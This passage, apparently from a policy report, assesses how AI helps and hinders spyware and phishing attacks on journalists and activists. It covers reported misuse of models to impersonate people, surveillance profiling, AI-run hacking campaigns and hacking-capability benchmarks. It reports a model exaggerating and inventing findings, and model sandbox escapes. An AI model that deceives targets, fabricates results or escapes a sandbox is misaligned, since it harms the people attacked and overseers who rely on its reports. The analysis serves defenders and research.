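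The identity was elaborate, but the attackers managed it badly. The sender's displayed name changed mid-exchange. When Alecci asked for a safer way to see the supposed evidence, they took three weeks to reply and then repeated the technique that had already failed. The Citizen Lab takes their narrow range of techniques as a sign of a tight budget. They evidently had time to invent the story but not to keep it consistent, which suggests that labour did limit this group. An AI model could plausibly have kept the name consistent and replied within minutes.

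There is some experimental evidence that AI can sustain a deception of this sort. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks befriending people online before luring them into fake investments. The researchers told 22 participants to expect a week of texting with two people, but one was an AI model.

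Participants trusted the AI model more than the human operator. Of the 22 participants, 46 percent (about ten people) complied with the model's request, compared with 18 percent (about four) for the human's. The difference in trust was statistically significant, but the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. An activist who has been hacked before is also likely to be warier of strangers than a study volunteer is.

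Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff made contact with victims and built up their trust. No comparable figure exists for hack-for-hire groups, so this may be the best available hint of how much labour long deceptions take. The figure is a share of staff, not costs, and many of the workers are trafficking victims who earn little or nothing. Scripts also let each worker handle dozens of conversations. A script would be less useful with an investigative journalist who asks awkward questions, so AI could make a bigger difference with such targets.

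Anthropic has seen attackers use AI to deceive people in live conversations. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur armed groups. Over several days, Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Without AI, the operator would have needed an Arabic speaker, though Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to inform.

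In another case, which Anthropic links to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts to copy his style and then held political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also used nearly 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They seem to have wanted political influence, but impersonating someone activists trust would be just as useful for hacking them.

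### UTA0388

The clearest public example of AI-assisted phishing against civil society comes from UTA0388, a group aligned with China. The security company Volexity described its campaigns in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). The group sent emails in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German from invented researchers at invented organisations. In later waves, it held harmless conversations with its targets before sending them a link to malware.

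OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) confirms from the AI provider's side that the group used AI. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with UTA0388's, and at least one email address used to register them had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The account holders used ChatGPT to draft emails in several languages, adjust the tone to local habits and help with routine code. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and organisations associated with ethnic and political groups that criticise the Chinese Communist Party.

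The Citizen Lab's investigation names some of these organisations. Someone using an email address that Volexity had linked to the campaign also wrote to the World Uyghur Congress and to a Tibetan activist. The two emails were almost identical, so a simple template could have produced them. The lab is inconsistent about whether UTA0388 is the same group as GLITTER CARP, the other Chinese group in its report, or a separate group that coordinates with it.

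AI helped UTA0388 write more fluently and work faster, but OpenAI found no new offensive capability. The uplift could still be substantial, because an attacker who can do familiar things in five languages with fewer staff can reach more people. However, Volexity noted that many of the group's messages were incoherent. It has medium confidence that the group sent some of them with little or no human oversight, using automation that may or may not have involved a language model. The group seems to have accepted lower quality in order to send more messages.

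The operators also looked into using the Chinese model DeepSeek to compile lists of targets and write to each of them automatically. OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead. No one has published how many recipients fell for the emails, or how many people the group would have reached without AI.

### Running servers

Phishing attackers have to register web addresses, rent servers and build fake login pages. The Citizen Lab traced more than a hundred such addresses to GLITTER CARP, some in use since 2023. The group reused them against Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong targets, which saved work but also let investigators link the attacks.

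This work probably didn't slow attackers much even before AI, because hosting is cheap and ready-made phishing kits exist. With licensed spyware, the vendor designs the server network and helps the customer operate it. AI can still take over much of the remaining work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation in which AI registered the addresses, configured the servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins, while the human operator mostly adjusted the instructions. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

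That operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly governments and defence companies but also think tanks. Its staff were already skilled, so the case shows AI saving labour rather than giving a newcomer a new ability. Anthropic's separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse does suggest that skill is becoming less important, because it found that the most dangerous users now stand out for how they organise AI's work rather than for their technical ability.

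### What AI companies have seen of surveillance

The evidence from 2025 consists mostly of plans. In February, OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) described accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool ran on other companies' models.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning more accounts. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to create social media* reports that one had designed promotional material, supposedly for a government client, for a system that would search social media for political, ethnic or religious content. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* reports that another had drafted a proposal for tracking the movements of Uyghurs and comparing them with police records. OpenAI could not verify whether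 any government body used the monitoring tool, and the banned accounts did not use ChatGPT for the monitoring itself. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of individual users rather than large-scale adoption by institutions.

A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state group that had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a handful of them. It lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies as targets, but no NGOs, media organisations or dissidents. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

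The case is still relevant to civil society because Claude also sorted the stolen data. In one example, it spent two to six hours extracting a database, judging which parts were valuable and writing a summary. The human operator reviewed the result in five to 20 minutes. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

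By September 2026, Anthropic had found AI in the daily work of several security agencies and their contractors:

| Operation | People watched | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious affairs office | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Translated sources and wrote dossiers on individuals |
| Chinese operation in Syria | Uyghurs in Syria and journalists in the Uyghur diaspora | Turned messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles |
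| Local Chinese state security bureau | Activists abroad and human rights organisations | Wrote daily briefings and a staff manual on using AI |
| Probable contractor for the Chinese government | Dissidents, minorities and foreign media | Scored 15 to 30 or more articles a day for political sensitivity |
| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Users of about 25 million SIM cards | Wrote software for a national interception system |

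None of these operations used Anthropic's most capable models. Reading and summarising large amounts of text apparently does not require them, whereas exploit development improved greatly with Claude Mythos Preview. An estimate of uplift based only on the newest models would miss much of the help governments already get.

The reports do not prove that surveillance agencies adopted AI between 2025 and 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI have different users and each can observe only its own models. But the staff manual is good evidence that at least one agency had moved beyond individual officers trying out a chatbot.

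### Does reading limit how many people a state can watch?

AI may help a repressive state most by reading stolen data. A government can collect far more than its staff can read. If AI does the reading, the government could watch more people without any new way of breaking into phones.

The best evidence for this comes from the Chinese religious affairs office. According to Anthropic, it once had many teams of analysts, and now a single office produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. We can't tell from "many teams" how many analysts there were, and the reports matter little if nobody acts on them. But the change suggests that analysts' time had been a major limit on how many people the office could profile.

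Most of the material in these cases was public or came from chat groups that someone had joined or monitored. The documented case closest to reading a hacked phone is the Russian operation, in which the group exported the WhatsApp conversations of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials and used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. No public case appears to show a government using AI to read a journalist's messages after infecting the phone with Pegasus or copying it with Cellebrite's tools.

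There is even less evidence about audio. The Malian system captures phone calls as well as texts and call records, can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, and writes a dossier on any number an officer enters. Claude helped build the system, but other models running on the customer's own computers do the analysis, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it from working. Nobody outside Mali's government seems to know how well it works or whom the intelligence service has used it on.

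The argument that AI speeds up searches of seized phones rests on inference, but the inference is strong. Suppose police confiscate 50 phones at a protest, each with 20,000 messages. An analyst who reads 1,000 messages an hour would need 1,000 hours, or about six months full-time. If an AI model selected the most suspicious 2 percent, the analyst could read those in 20 hours. A state does not need AI to punish one person, since police in Jordan took screenshots of one activist's phone by hand and had enough for an indictment. AI would matter more for searching all 50 phones and finding out who else was involved.

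The argument is weaker for licensed spyware. Under the leaked 2022 Predator offer, a customer could monitor only ten phones at a time. Even if each phone kept one analyst busy full-time at €30,000 a year, the ten salaries would come to €300,000, less than 4 percent of the €8 million licence. A government that can afford the licence can usually afford the analysts, unless they need to know a rare language. AI might still let it get more from each phone, for example by going through years of old messages, and move on to the next target sooner.

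AI's mistakes also limit the benefit, though perhaps less than in ordinary espionage. A spy agency that acts on passwords a model made up wastes its own time. When police question the wrong activist because a model misread a joke, the activist suffers most of the harm, and a government that wants to intimidate people may not mind. Such a government is also free to skip careful checking of the output, and so keep more of the labour savings.

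Officers also have to act on the results, for example by questioning people and following their movements, as the police academy student proposed for the ten citizens. If AI produces thousands of reports a month, the number of officers may become the new bottleneck. Sorting people by how much attention they deserve would then be more useful to the state than finding more of them.

### Which attackers gain most

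Better messages are of little use to a customer with zero-click spyware, because the target doesn't have to respond to a message. AI could still help that customer choose phone numbers and read the stolen data. Customers with one-click spyware have more to gain from better messages, but their licences still cap the number of phones.

Hack-for-hire groups, which have no such cap, could use AI to take on more clients, work in more languages and pursue each target for longer. Their limits would then be the number of paying clients and how quickly email providers and investigators expose them. Cheaper labour might also lower their prices, because contractors compete and clients can switch easily. Spyware vendors face less pressure to cut prices because few companies sell a working zero-click attack.

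State agencies that hold large collections of messages, posts and call records probably gain the most from AI's ability to read them. They can start without a spyware licence or a contractor, because they can get data from telephone companies, open sources and confiscated phones. But if a critic lives abroad and uses encrypted messaging, the state still has to break into a device or an account, or find someone in the critic's circle who will talk.

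AI may help people with no organisation behind them the most, relative to what they could do before. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against 42 political parties, media organisations, think tanks and related targets in Europe, and got into at least 14 of them. According to Anthropic, this person stole party membership records and 15,000 messages from one mailbox, tried to get into the accounts of a news outlet's editorial staff, and built a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The hacktivist must have had some skill, and nobody knows how much one person could have done without AI. But until recently, handling that much stolen data would have taken a team, and this attacker had no government budget or client to pay for one.

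## How defences change the estimate

Gross uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI if defences do not change. Net uplift is what remains once defenders use AI too.

In an invented example, a hack-for-hire group writes to 1,000 people and gets into 40 accounts. With AI it gets into 80, so gross uplift is 2. Email providers then use AI to stop half of the attacks that would have worked. If their filters protect everyone, the group is back to 40 break-ins and net uplift is 1. If the filters cover only 800 of the 1,000 people, the group gets into 48 accounts and net uplift is 1.2, but this average for all of civil society hides a split. The 800 people with filters suffer 32 break-ins, the same as before AI. Break-ins among the other 200 double from eight to 16, which raises their share of the victims from a fifth to a third.

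### Protections on the phone

Most spyware chains depend on errors in how software handles memory. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a defence against these errors that is built into all models of the iPhone 17 and the iPhone Air. The phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag and shuts down an app that tries to use a block without the matching tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, and a block's tag changes when the block is reused, so a tag for one block does not give access to the next, and an old tag stops working.

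Apple aimed this defence mainly at the spyware industry. Its own attack team spent five years trying to break the design. The team also tried to rebuild real spyware chains on protected devices, but could not restore any of them, even with new flaws swapped in. Normally, a spyware vendor that loses one memory flaw can substitute another, so an AI model that finds flaws cheaply supplies replacements. If Apple is right, those replacements are worth much less on these phones, and attackers also need new techniques.

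Apple ran these tests on its own product. In May 2026, Calif, an outside security team, reported an exploit that worked on a Mac despite the protection. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* quotes the team as saying that Claude Mythos Preview helped. Older iPhones lack the necessary chip and get only the parts of the defence that work in software.

Apple began this work years before AI could write exploits, so it raises the baseline cost of an attack and is not a defensive use of AI. But an estimate that leaves it out will apply the costs of attacking old phones to new ones.

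Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, does not need a new chip, but the owner has to switch it on and give up some functions, including most message attachments. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026) quotes an Apple spokesperson as saying the company is not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in this mode. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's Security Lab, said his team had seen no evidence of one either, though Apple and his team could both have missed an attack that left no trace.

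There is also direct evidence that Lockdown Mode works. According to Particle's *Apple Says No Devices in Lockdown Mode Have Been Hacked*, the Citizen Lab has documented it blocking Pegasus and Predator, and Google has found that some spyware abandons an infection on detecting it. Vendors probably design spyware to do this because a failed attempt could expose a valuable exploit. If AI made exploits cheap to replace, Lockdown Mode would deter vendors less.

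The nearest Android equivalent is Advanced Protection Mode. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) explains that it blocks apps from unknown sources, turns on memory tagging where the hardware allows it and prevents new USB data connections while the screen is locked. It also restarts a phone that has been locked for three days, which makes the phone's contents much harder to extract. Jordan's intelligence service held one activist's phone for a week before connecting it to a Cellebrite tool, so this feature could have restarted the phone first. As of May 2026, the mode required Android 16 and was available only on Google's Pixel phones.

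*Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) describes a round of Apple's threat notifications from late October. One recipient, the Turkey-based journalist Ragıp Soylu, said it was his third that year. Alerts evidently do not stop spyware customers from trying again, but they can make each attempt riskier by prompting victims to go to investigators. After a round of alerts in April 2025, two journalists let the Citizen Lab examine their phones. Apple keeps its detection methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI has improved them.

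### Can phone makers find flaws first?

Apple and Google had early access to Mythos Preview as launch partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too.

Phone makers have some advantages over spyware vendors. They have all their own source code, and can remove a flaw from every updated phone at once. They also need to fix only one flaw to break an exploit chain. Suppose a chain uses three flaws and the maker has a 20 percent chance of finding each one within a year. The chain then has about a 51 percent chance of lasting the year. If AI raises the maker's chance to 50 percent per flaw, the chain's chance falls to 12.5 percent.

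But vendors can also use AI to search for vulnerabilities. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that when both sides invest more, the extra investment tends to help attackers if overall investment is low and defenders if it is high.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a phone has 100 flaws, and a vendor and the phone's maker independently find the same share *x* of them. The vendor can use only the flaws that it has found and the maker has not:

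100 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, the vendor has nine it can use. At 50 percent it has 25, and at 90 percent it has nine again. Better AI on both sides therefore helps the vendor until each side finds half the flaws, and hurts it after that. Nobody knows what percentage applies to current phones, and every new feature can add more flaws.

Makers also have to fix the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift in the company's support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes, which suggests that these later steps are now the slow part. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, maintainers of open-source software, some of which runs on phones, are under unprecedented stress from bug reports, many of them AI-generated.

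Software fixes affect real campaigns. The Citizen Lab believes an Apple update has since closed the zero-click route the attackers used on the Serbian student activist. The update protects future targets who install it.

### Fixes that arrive late or never

The maker's discoveries do not reduce the vendor's stock of flaws that work on phones that get no updates. They may even increase it, because attackers can learn where to look from a published fix. More defensive AI could therefore widen the security gap between phones that get updates and phones that don't.

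Murphy and Stone make a similar argument about companies. They use "trailing-edge organisations" to mean those that rely on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

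Writing the fix is seldom the slowest step. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, reports that makers met its disclosure deadline, normally 90 days, for 96.9 percent of the flaws it found. Microsoft released a fix about two months before WannaCry, but the worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers.

Murphy and Stone say many companies with weak defences have escaped attack because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. They expect AI to remove this protection by making each additional attack cheaper, letting less skilled people take part and making culprits harder to identify. They also predicted in 2025 that attackers would exploit newly announced flaws faster, and Google's 2026 figures support that prediction.

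The argument applies only partly to civil society. Criminals may skip victims who have no money, but governments hack journalists for political reasons. Prosecution rarely deters a state from spying on its own critics, so better concealment would change little. But obscurity has probably protected many junior staff, relatives and local reporters who were not worth an expensive infection or a week of an analyst's time. If attacks become cheaper, the risk to these people would rise the most.

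Some people cannot get a security fix even if they want one. Murphy and Stone describe how owners of devices affected by Heartbleed, a serious flaw discovered in 2014, had to wait weeks for manufacturers to adapt the fix. Some manufacturers never adapted it because they had gone out of business. Owners of cheap Android phones often depend on the manufacturer in the same way.

### The case that AI favours defenders

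*The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026), an article on the national security site Lawfare, argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers because attackers depend on deception, defenders depend on detection, and AI is better at detection. In Maschmeyer's view, AI lets attackers do more with fewer people but does not necessarily make them better at getting in and staying hidden. It makes defenders both more efficient and more effective, especially large organisations with a lot of data for a model to analyse. Automation should therefore change least when capable states attack well-defended targets.

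Maschmeyer points out that the Chinese group that used Claude in 2025 failed against most of its targets. In another case, hacktivists used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. A month earlier, a group working without AI had taken more than 15 times as much.

These cases are weak evidence about effectiveness. We can't conclude much from a high failure rate without knowing how often the same attackers fail without AI, and the amount of data stolen is a poor measure of skill. Maschmeyer's article also appeared on 8 April 2026, before most of that year's progress in exploit development, and his claim that models struggle to produce original exploits now looks too strong. The phishing experiments suggest that models can deceive people too, although he also counts hiding from security software as deception.

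His conclusion about poorly defended targets depends less on these claims. He expects AI to greatly strengthen "authoritarian repression", because attackers can automate common tools and use them against people without adequate security. Small organisations that cannot afford AI defences would "bear the brunt". His optimism about everyone else also depends on organisations installing fixes faster than they do now.

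### An NGO with good phones and no security team

An NGO whose staff carry new iPhones but which has no security specialist fits both descriptions. Apple defends the phones, and the NGO benefits through automatic updates. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that organisations with weak defences gain indirectly from AI when their suppliers use it to fix flaws. But AI tools that monitor a network or list computers with missing updates need someone to install them and respond to their warnings.

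The NGO's net uplift therefore depends on what the attacker goes after. The last column below gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Target | Main defender | How defensive AI reaches the NGO | Likely net uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New iPhone in Lockdown Mode | Apple | Automatic updates | Low, possibly below 1 |
| Phone that no longer gets updates | Its owner | Hardly at all | Close to gross uplift |
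| Email account | Email provider | The provider's filters and alerts | Somewhere in between |
| Office computers and servers | The NGO | Only if someone runs the tools | Close to gross uplift |

Email providers can stop even careful deception. In May 2025, Google spotted and blocked a highly personalised attack on Keir Giles, an expert on the Russian military, by someone posing as a US State Department employee. It is not publicly known whether AI helped detect it. An NGO that runs its own mail server would not have had Google's help.

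A security team does not guarantee safety either. Al Jazeera has a technology team, and attackers still infected its devices.

One neglected phone can also expose colleagues whose phones are well protected. Suppose ten people share a group chat, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of infecting each well-protected phone. If all ten phones are well protected, the attacker has about a 10 percent chance of infecting at least one. If one of them is an old phone with a 20 percent chance of infection, that chance rises to about 27 percent. Replacing the old phone would help the group more than improving the other nine.

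More secure phones may also lead attackers to change their methods. Ó Cearbhaill told CyberScoop that the growing difficulty of using products like Pegasus was "pushing others to try and use tactics for physical access", as the Serbian authorities had done with Cellebrite's tools. If governments respond this way, remote infections could fall while the number of people under surveillance stays the same. An estimate that counts only remote attacks would then overstate how much the defences protect people.

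### AI in spyware forensics

No published investigation appears to credit AI with finding spyware on an activist's phone. Civil society investigators rely mainly on two free tools. AndroidQF collects data from a phone, and the Mobile Verification Toolkit checks that data for known traces of spyware. Amnesty International's *Strengthening the tools behind consensual forensics investigations* (2026) cites an independent assessment which found that these are still the go-to open-source tools for human rights groups.

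Corporate investigators have adopted AI much faster. Forensic Focus' *Magnet Forensics Shares The 2026 State Of Enterprise DFIR Report* describes a survey of more than 360 private-sector specialists, 68 percent of whom used AI in their investigations, up from 20 percent in 2024. Magnet Forensics sells forensic software. The figure covers all kinds of corporate cases, and few are likely to involve mercenary spyware.

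Civil society groups have good reasons to be more cautious. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) see uses for AI in generating leads, sorting documents and helping with code, but ask how a model's errors would affect conclusions that must withstand scrutiny. A false all-clear could leave a journalist's sources exposed, and a false alarm could discredit an investigator in court.

Better records may help investigators sooner than AI does. Android normally overwrites its logs quickly, but activists often ask for help months or years after an attack. Intrusion Logging, which Google added to Advanced Protection Mode in May 2026, saves encrypted records to the owner's Google account about once a day. These records can show when someone unlocked the phone, which apps were installed or removed, and which servers the phone contacted, but they cover only the period after the owner turns the feature on.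 Amnesty International, which advised Google on the feature, calls it the first of its kind from a major phone maker.

AI could help search these much larger logs for unusual patterns, including traces of uncatalogued spyware. But the logs can include a person's browsing history, so sending them to a commercial AI service could create a new privacy risk. A model that runs on the investigators' own computers would be safer, even if it were less capable.

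### Access to defensive AI

The launch partners Anthropic has named for Project Glasswing are technology and security companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation. None is a human rights or media organisation.

The International Civil Society Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders*, whose signatories include leaders at Plan International and Sightsavers, describes a "Mythos Window" of six to 12 months in which defenders have an advantage. If the window opened with the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would close between October 2026 and April 2027. The signatories welcome programmes that help nonprofits use AI, but say these do not protect them from AI-enabled attacks. They ask donors and companies to pay for security staff, shared warning centres and AI tools that no single organisation could afford.

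The letter is partly an appeal for money, and many of its signatories lead aid, health and development groups whose main worry may be criminals rather than spyware. Direct access to a powerful model would do little to protect an NGO's phones, because only the makers can fix the operating system. It would be more useful for checking the NGO's own website and servers, if someone on the staff could act on the results.

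Shared services can make up for some of the missing staff. Access Now's *Digital Security* page reports that its free helpline has assisted more than 3,000 members of civil society. Cloudflare's *Celebrating 12 years of Project Galileo* describes free protection for more than 3,400 websites in 120 countries, although this does not cover phones. Giving strong models to helplines and forensic labs would probably protect more people than giving them to individual NGOs, because one helpline specialist can check the output for hundreds of groups that have nobody to do it.

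## Tests of AI agents working alone

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line, that keeps acting until it finishes a task or runs out of budget. To test an agent's hacking ability, evaluators give it a goal in a sealed environment and limit how many tokens it can use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A program then checks whether the agent reached the goal. Because these tests need no volunteers or victims, evaluators can repeat them on every new model. Most of the hacking scores that AI companies and governments publish come from these tests.

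| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag set | A small program, file or website with a planted flaw | Retrieving the hidden string | Share of challenges solved |
| Real-flaw benchmark | Real software, often with a description of the flaw | Usually an exploit that works | Share of flaws exploited, or the rewards companies paid for them |
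| Cyber range | A position on a simulated network and a final goal | Completing steps, or reaching the goal | Average number of steps, or share of runs that reach the goal |
| Time horizon | Challenges with known or estimated expert times | Solving the challenge | Length of task, in expert time, at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate |

### Capture-the-flag sets

Cybench, one of the two benchmarks SaferAI used to link AI capability to risk, takes its 40 challenges from four hacking contests. The agent gets a short description, the files it needs and a command line. It succeeds only if it submits the exact hidden string, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work. The contests recorded how long the fastest human team took on each challenge, from two minutes to almost 25 hours, which gives evaluators an independent measure of difficulty.

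A solve rate depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. A model that solves a challenge in one attempt out of five has about an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten. The software developer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, including 99.2 percent with four attempts per challenge on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. A spyware vendor testing exploits in its own laboratory can also try repeatedly, since it loses only time and computing costs when an attempt fails. The success rate on the first attempt is a better guide to delivering an exploit to a target, where a failure can expose the attack.

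The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has its own 95 short challenges in four tiers of difficulty. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the expert-level challenges, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, GPT-5.4 52.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6 percent. The gap between the first two is too small to rank them, and newer models have since replaced all four.

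Capture-the-flag challenges test skills needed for one step of a spyware campaign, finding a way into the device. These include reading unfamiliar code and working out how to exploit a flaw. The challenges don't test choosing a target, deceiving someone or using stolen data. They are also easier than hacking a real phone in one important way, because each challenge is designed to have a solution. Someone studying an updated iPhone could spend months on code that contains no usable flaw.

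### Time horizons

A solve rate of 70 percent means little unless the reader knows how hard the challenges are. A time horizon expresses that difficulty in hours of expert work. The evaluators determine how long a human expert needs for each challenge, then run the model on all of them and estimate how its success rate falls as that time increases.

METR, a non-profit that developed the method for software engineering, fits a curve of roughly this form:

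P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time an expert takes to do the task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Some evaluators report the 50 percent horizon and others the 80 percent horizon, which is always shorter. If *b* is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of three hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 45 minutes.

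AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80 percent point. It estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's set.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any one model changes the later estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's figures for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

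Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin. With a doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon would have grown from Sonnet 4.5's level to about 40 minutes in half a year. Mythos Preview, released about that much later, solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, each of which takes an expert an estimated eight hours or more.

AISI can't say exactly how far ahead these models are, because its longest task takes experts 12 hours. The set also has only six long tasks, and few experts have been timed on them. AISI relies on estimates of expert time for more than half of the full set. Without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

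The safety research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks, working with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50 percent horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to roughly three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. This 360-fold increase equals about eight and a half doublings in seven years, which is consistent with the 9.8-month rate.

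These results depend heavily on the token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the faster doubling rate, that increase equals about ten months of progress. An attacker who cannot get the newest model may therefore be able to make up much of the difference by spending more on tokens for an older one.

Lyptus Research also found that open-source models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. An attacker can run an open model without a company watching the account or blocking requests. If the gap stays the same, a hack-for-hire group that wants this privacy has to use models with about half the time horizon of closed ones.

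Time horizons come closest to working days, the unit that DeepMind's cost method requires. But the tasks behind them cover only the technical work of finding and exploiting flaws, so time horizons don't measure deception, delivery or analysis.

Time horizons are also a poor basis for predicting when AI will build phone exploits. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki estimate that an expert's work on an iPhone exploit chain takes a couple of months, or roughly 340 working hours. A model's time horizon, starting from 10.5 hours and doubling every 5.7 months, would reach 340 hours in mid-2028. Yet XBOW's experts needed only six days to build their Chrome chain with a public OpenAI model. The Chrome result doesn't refute a forecast about iPhones, but it suggests that a horizon for short, self-contained tasks is a poor guide to when AI will be useful on long ones.

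### Benchmarks built from real flaws

BountyBench, the other benchmark that SaferAI used, contains 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. It has separate tests for finding a flaw, exploiting a known one and repairing it. Evaluators can report the total rewards for the flaws a model handles as well as its success rate. Dollar totals are easy to grasp, but they reflect what companies paid for reports, which can be far less than a spyware vendor would pay for a working attack. The largest reward is about an eighth of the $250,000 estimated value of XBOW's Chrome chain.

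The systems in BountyBench are mostly web applications and programming libraries, so it is more relevant to breaking into an organisation's website or server than to infecting a phone.

The tasks in ExploitGym and ExploitBench are closer to spyware because they include browser and operating system flaws. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes ExploitGym as a research collaboration led by the University of California, Berkeley. GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4 percent of ExploitGym in OpenAI's own tests, compared with about 17 percent for Mythos Preview, but the set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough.

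An increase of this size matters more for exploit chains than for single exploits. Under the same generous assumptions as before, with two candidate flaws per link, the chance of completing a three-link chain rises from 3 percent for Mythos Preview to about 30 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Both figures are surely too high for real phones, but the tenfold increase shows how a modest-looking gain on single flaws can change a vendor's chances of completing a chain.

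GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but it may have remembered some published solutions instead of working them out. The Italian technology company noze reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model's score fell from 100 to 39 percent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws. Part of the drop could be because the new flaws are harder. If memory explains most of it, the 39 percent is a better guide to how the model would do with a zero-day, which has no published solution.

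A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, usually includes several such tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports five capability tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, a set of Firefox flaws, OSS-Fuzz (a search through open-source programs) and CyScenarioBench (which uses longer scenarios). Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Testing only whether the models could find flaws would have missed most of the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

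Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests, and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the tests in its system card. Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it is better at finding flaws.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A Mythos score is therefore an upper estimate of what someone with an ordinary Fable account could get. How much less they would get depends on the safeguards, which a capability test does not measure.

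Benchmarks that use real flaws give more direct evidence than capture-the-flag challenges about how well AI agents can obtain a way in. Most of these benchmarks start from a known flaw, so they most resemble attacks on phones that lack the latest update. They don't cover what the customer does before or after the infection.

### Cyber ranges

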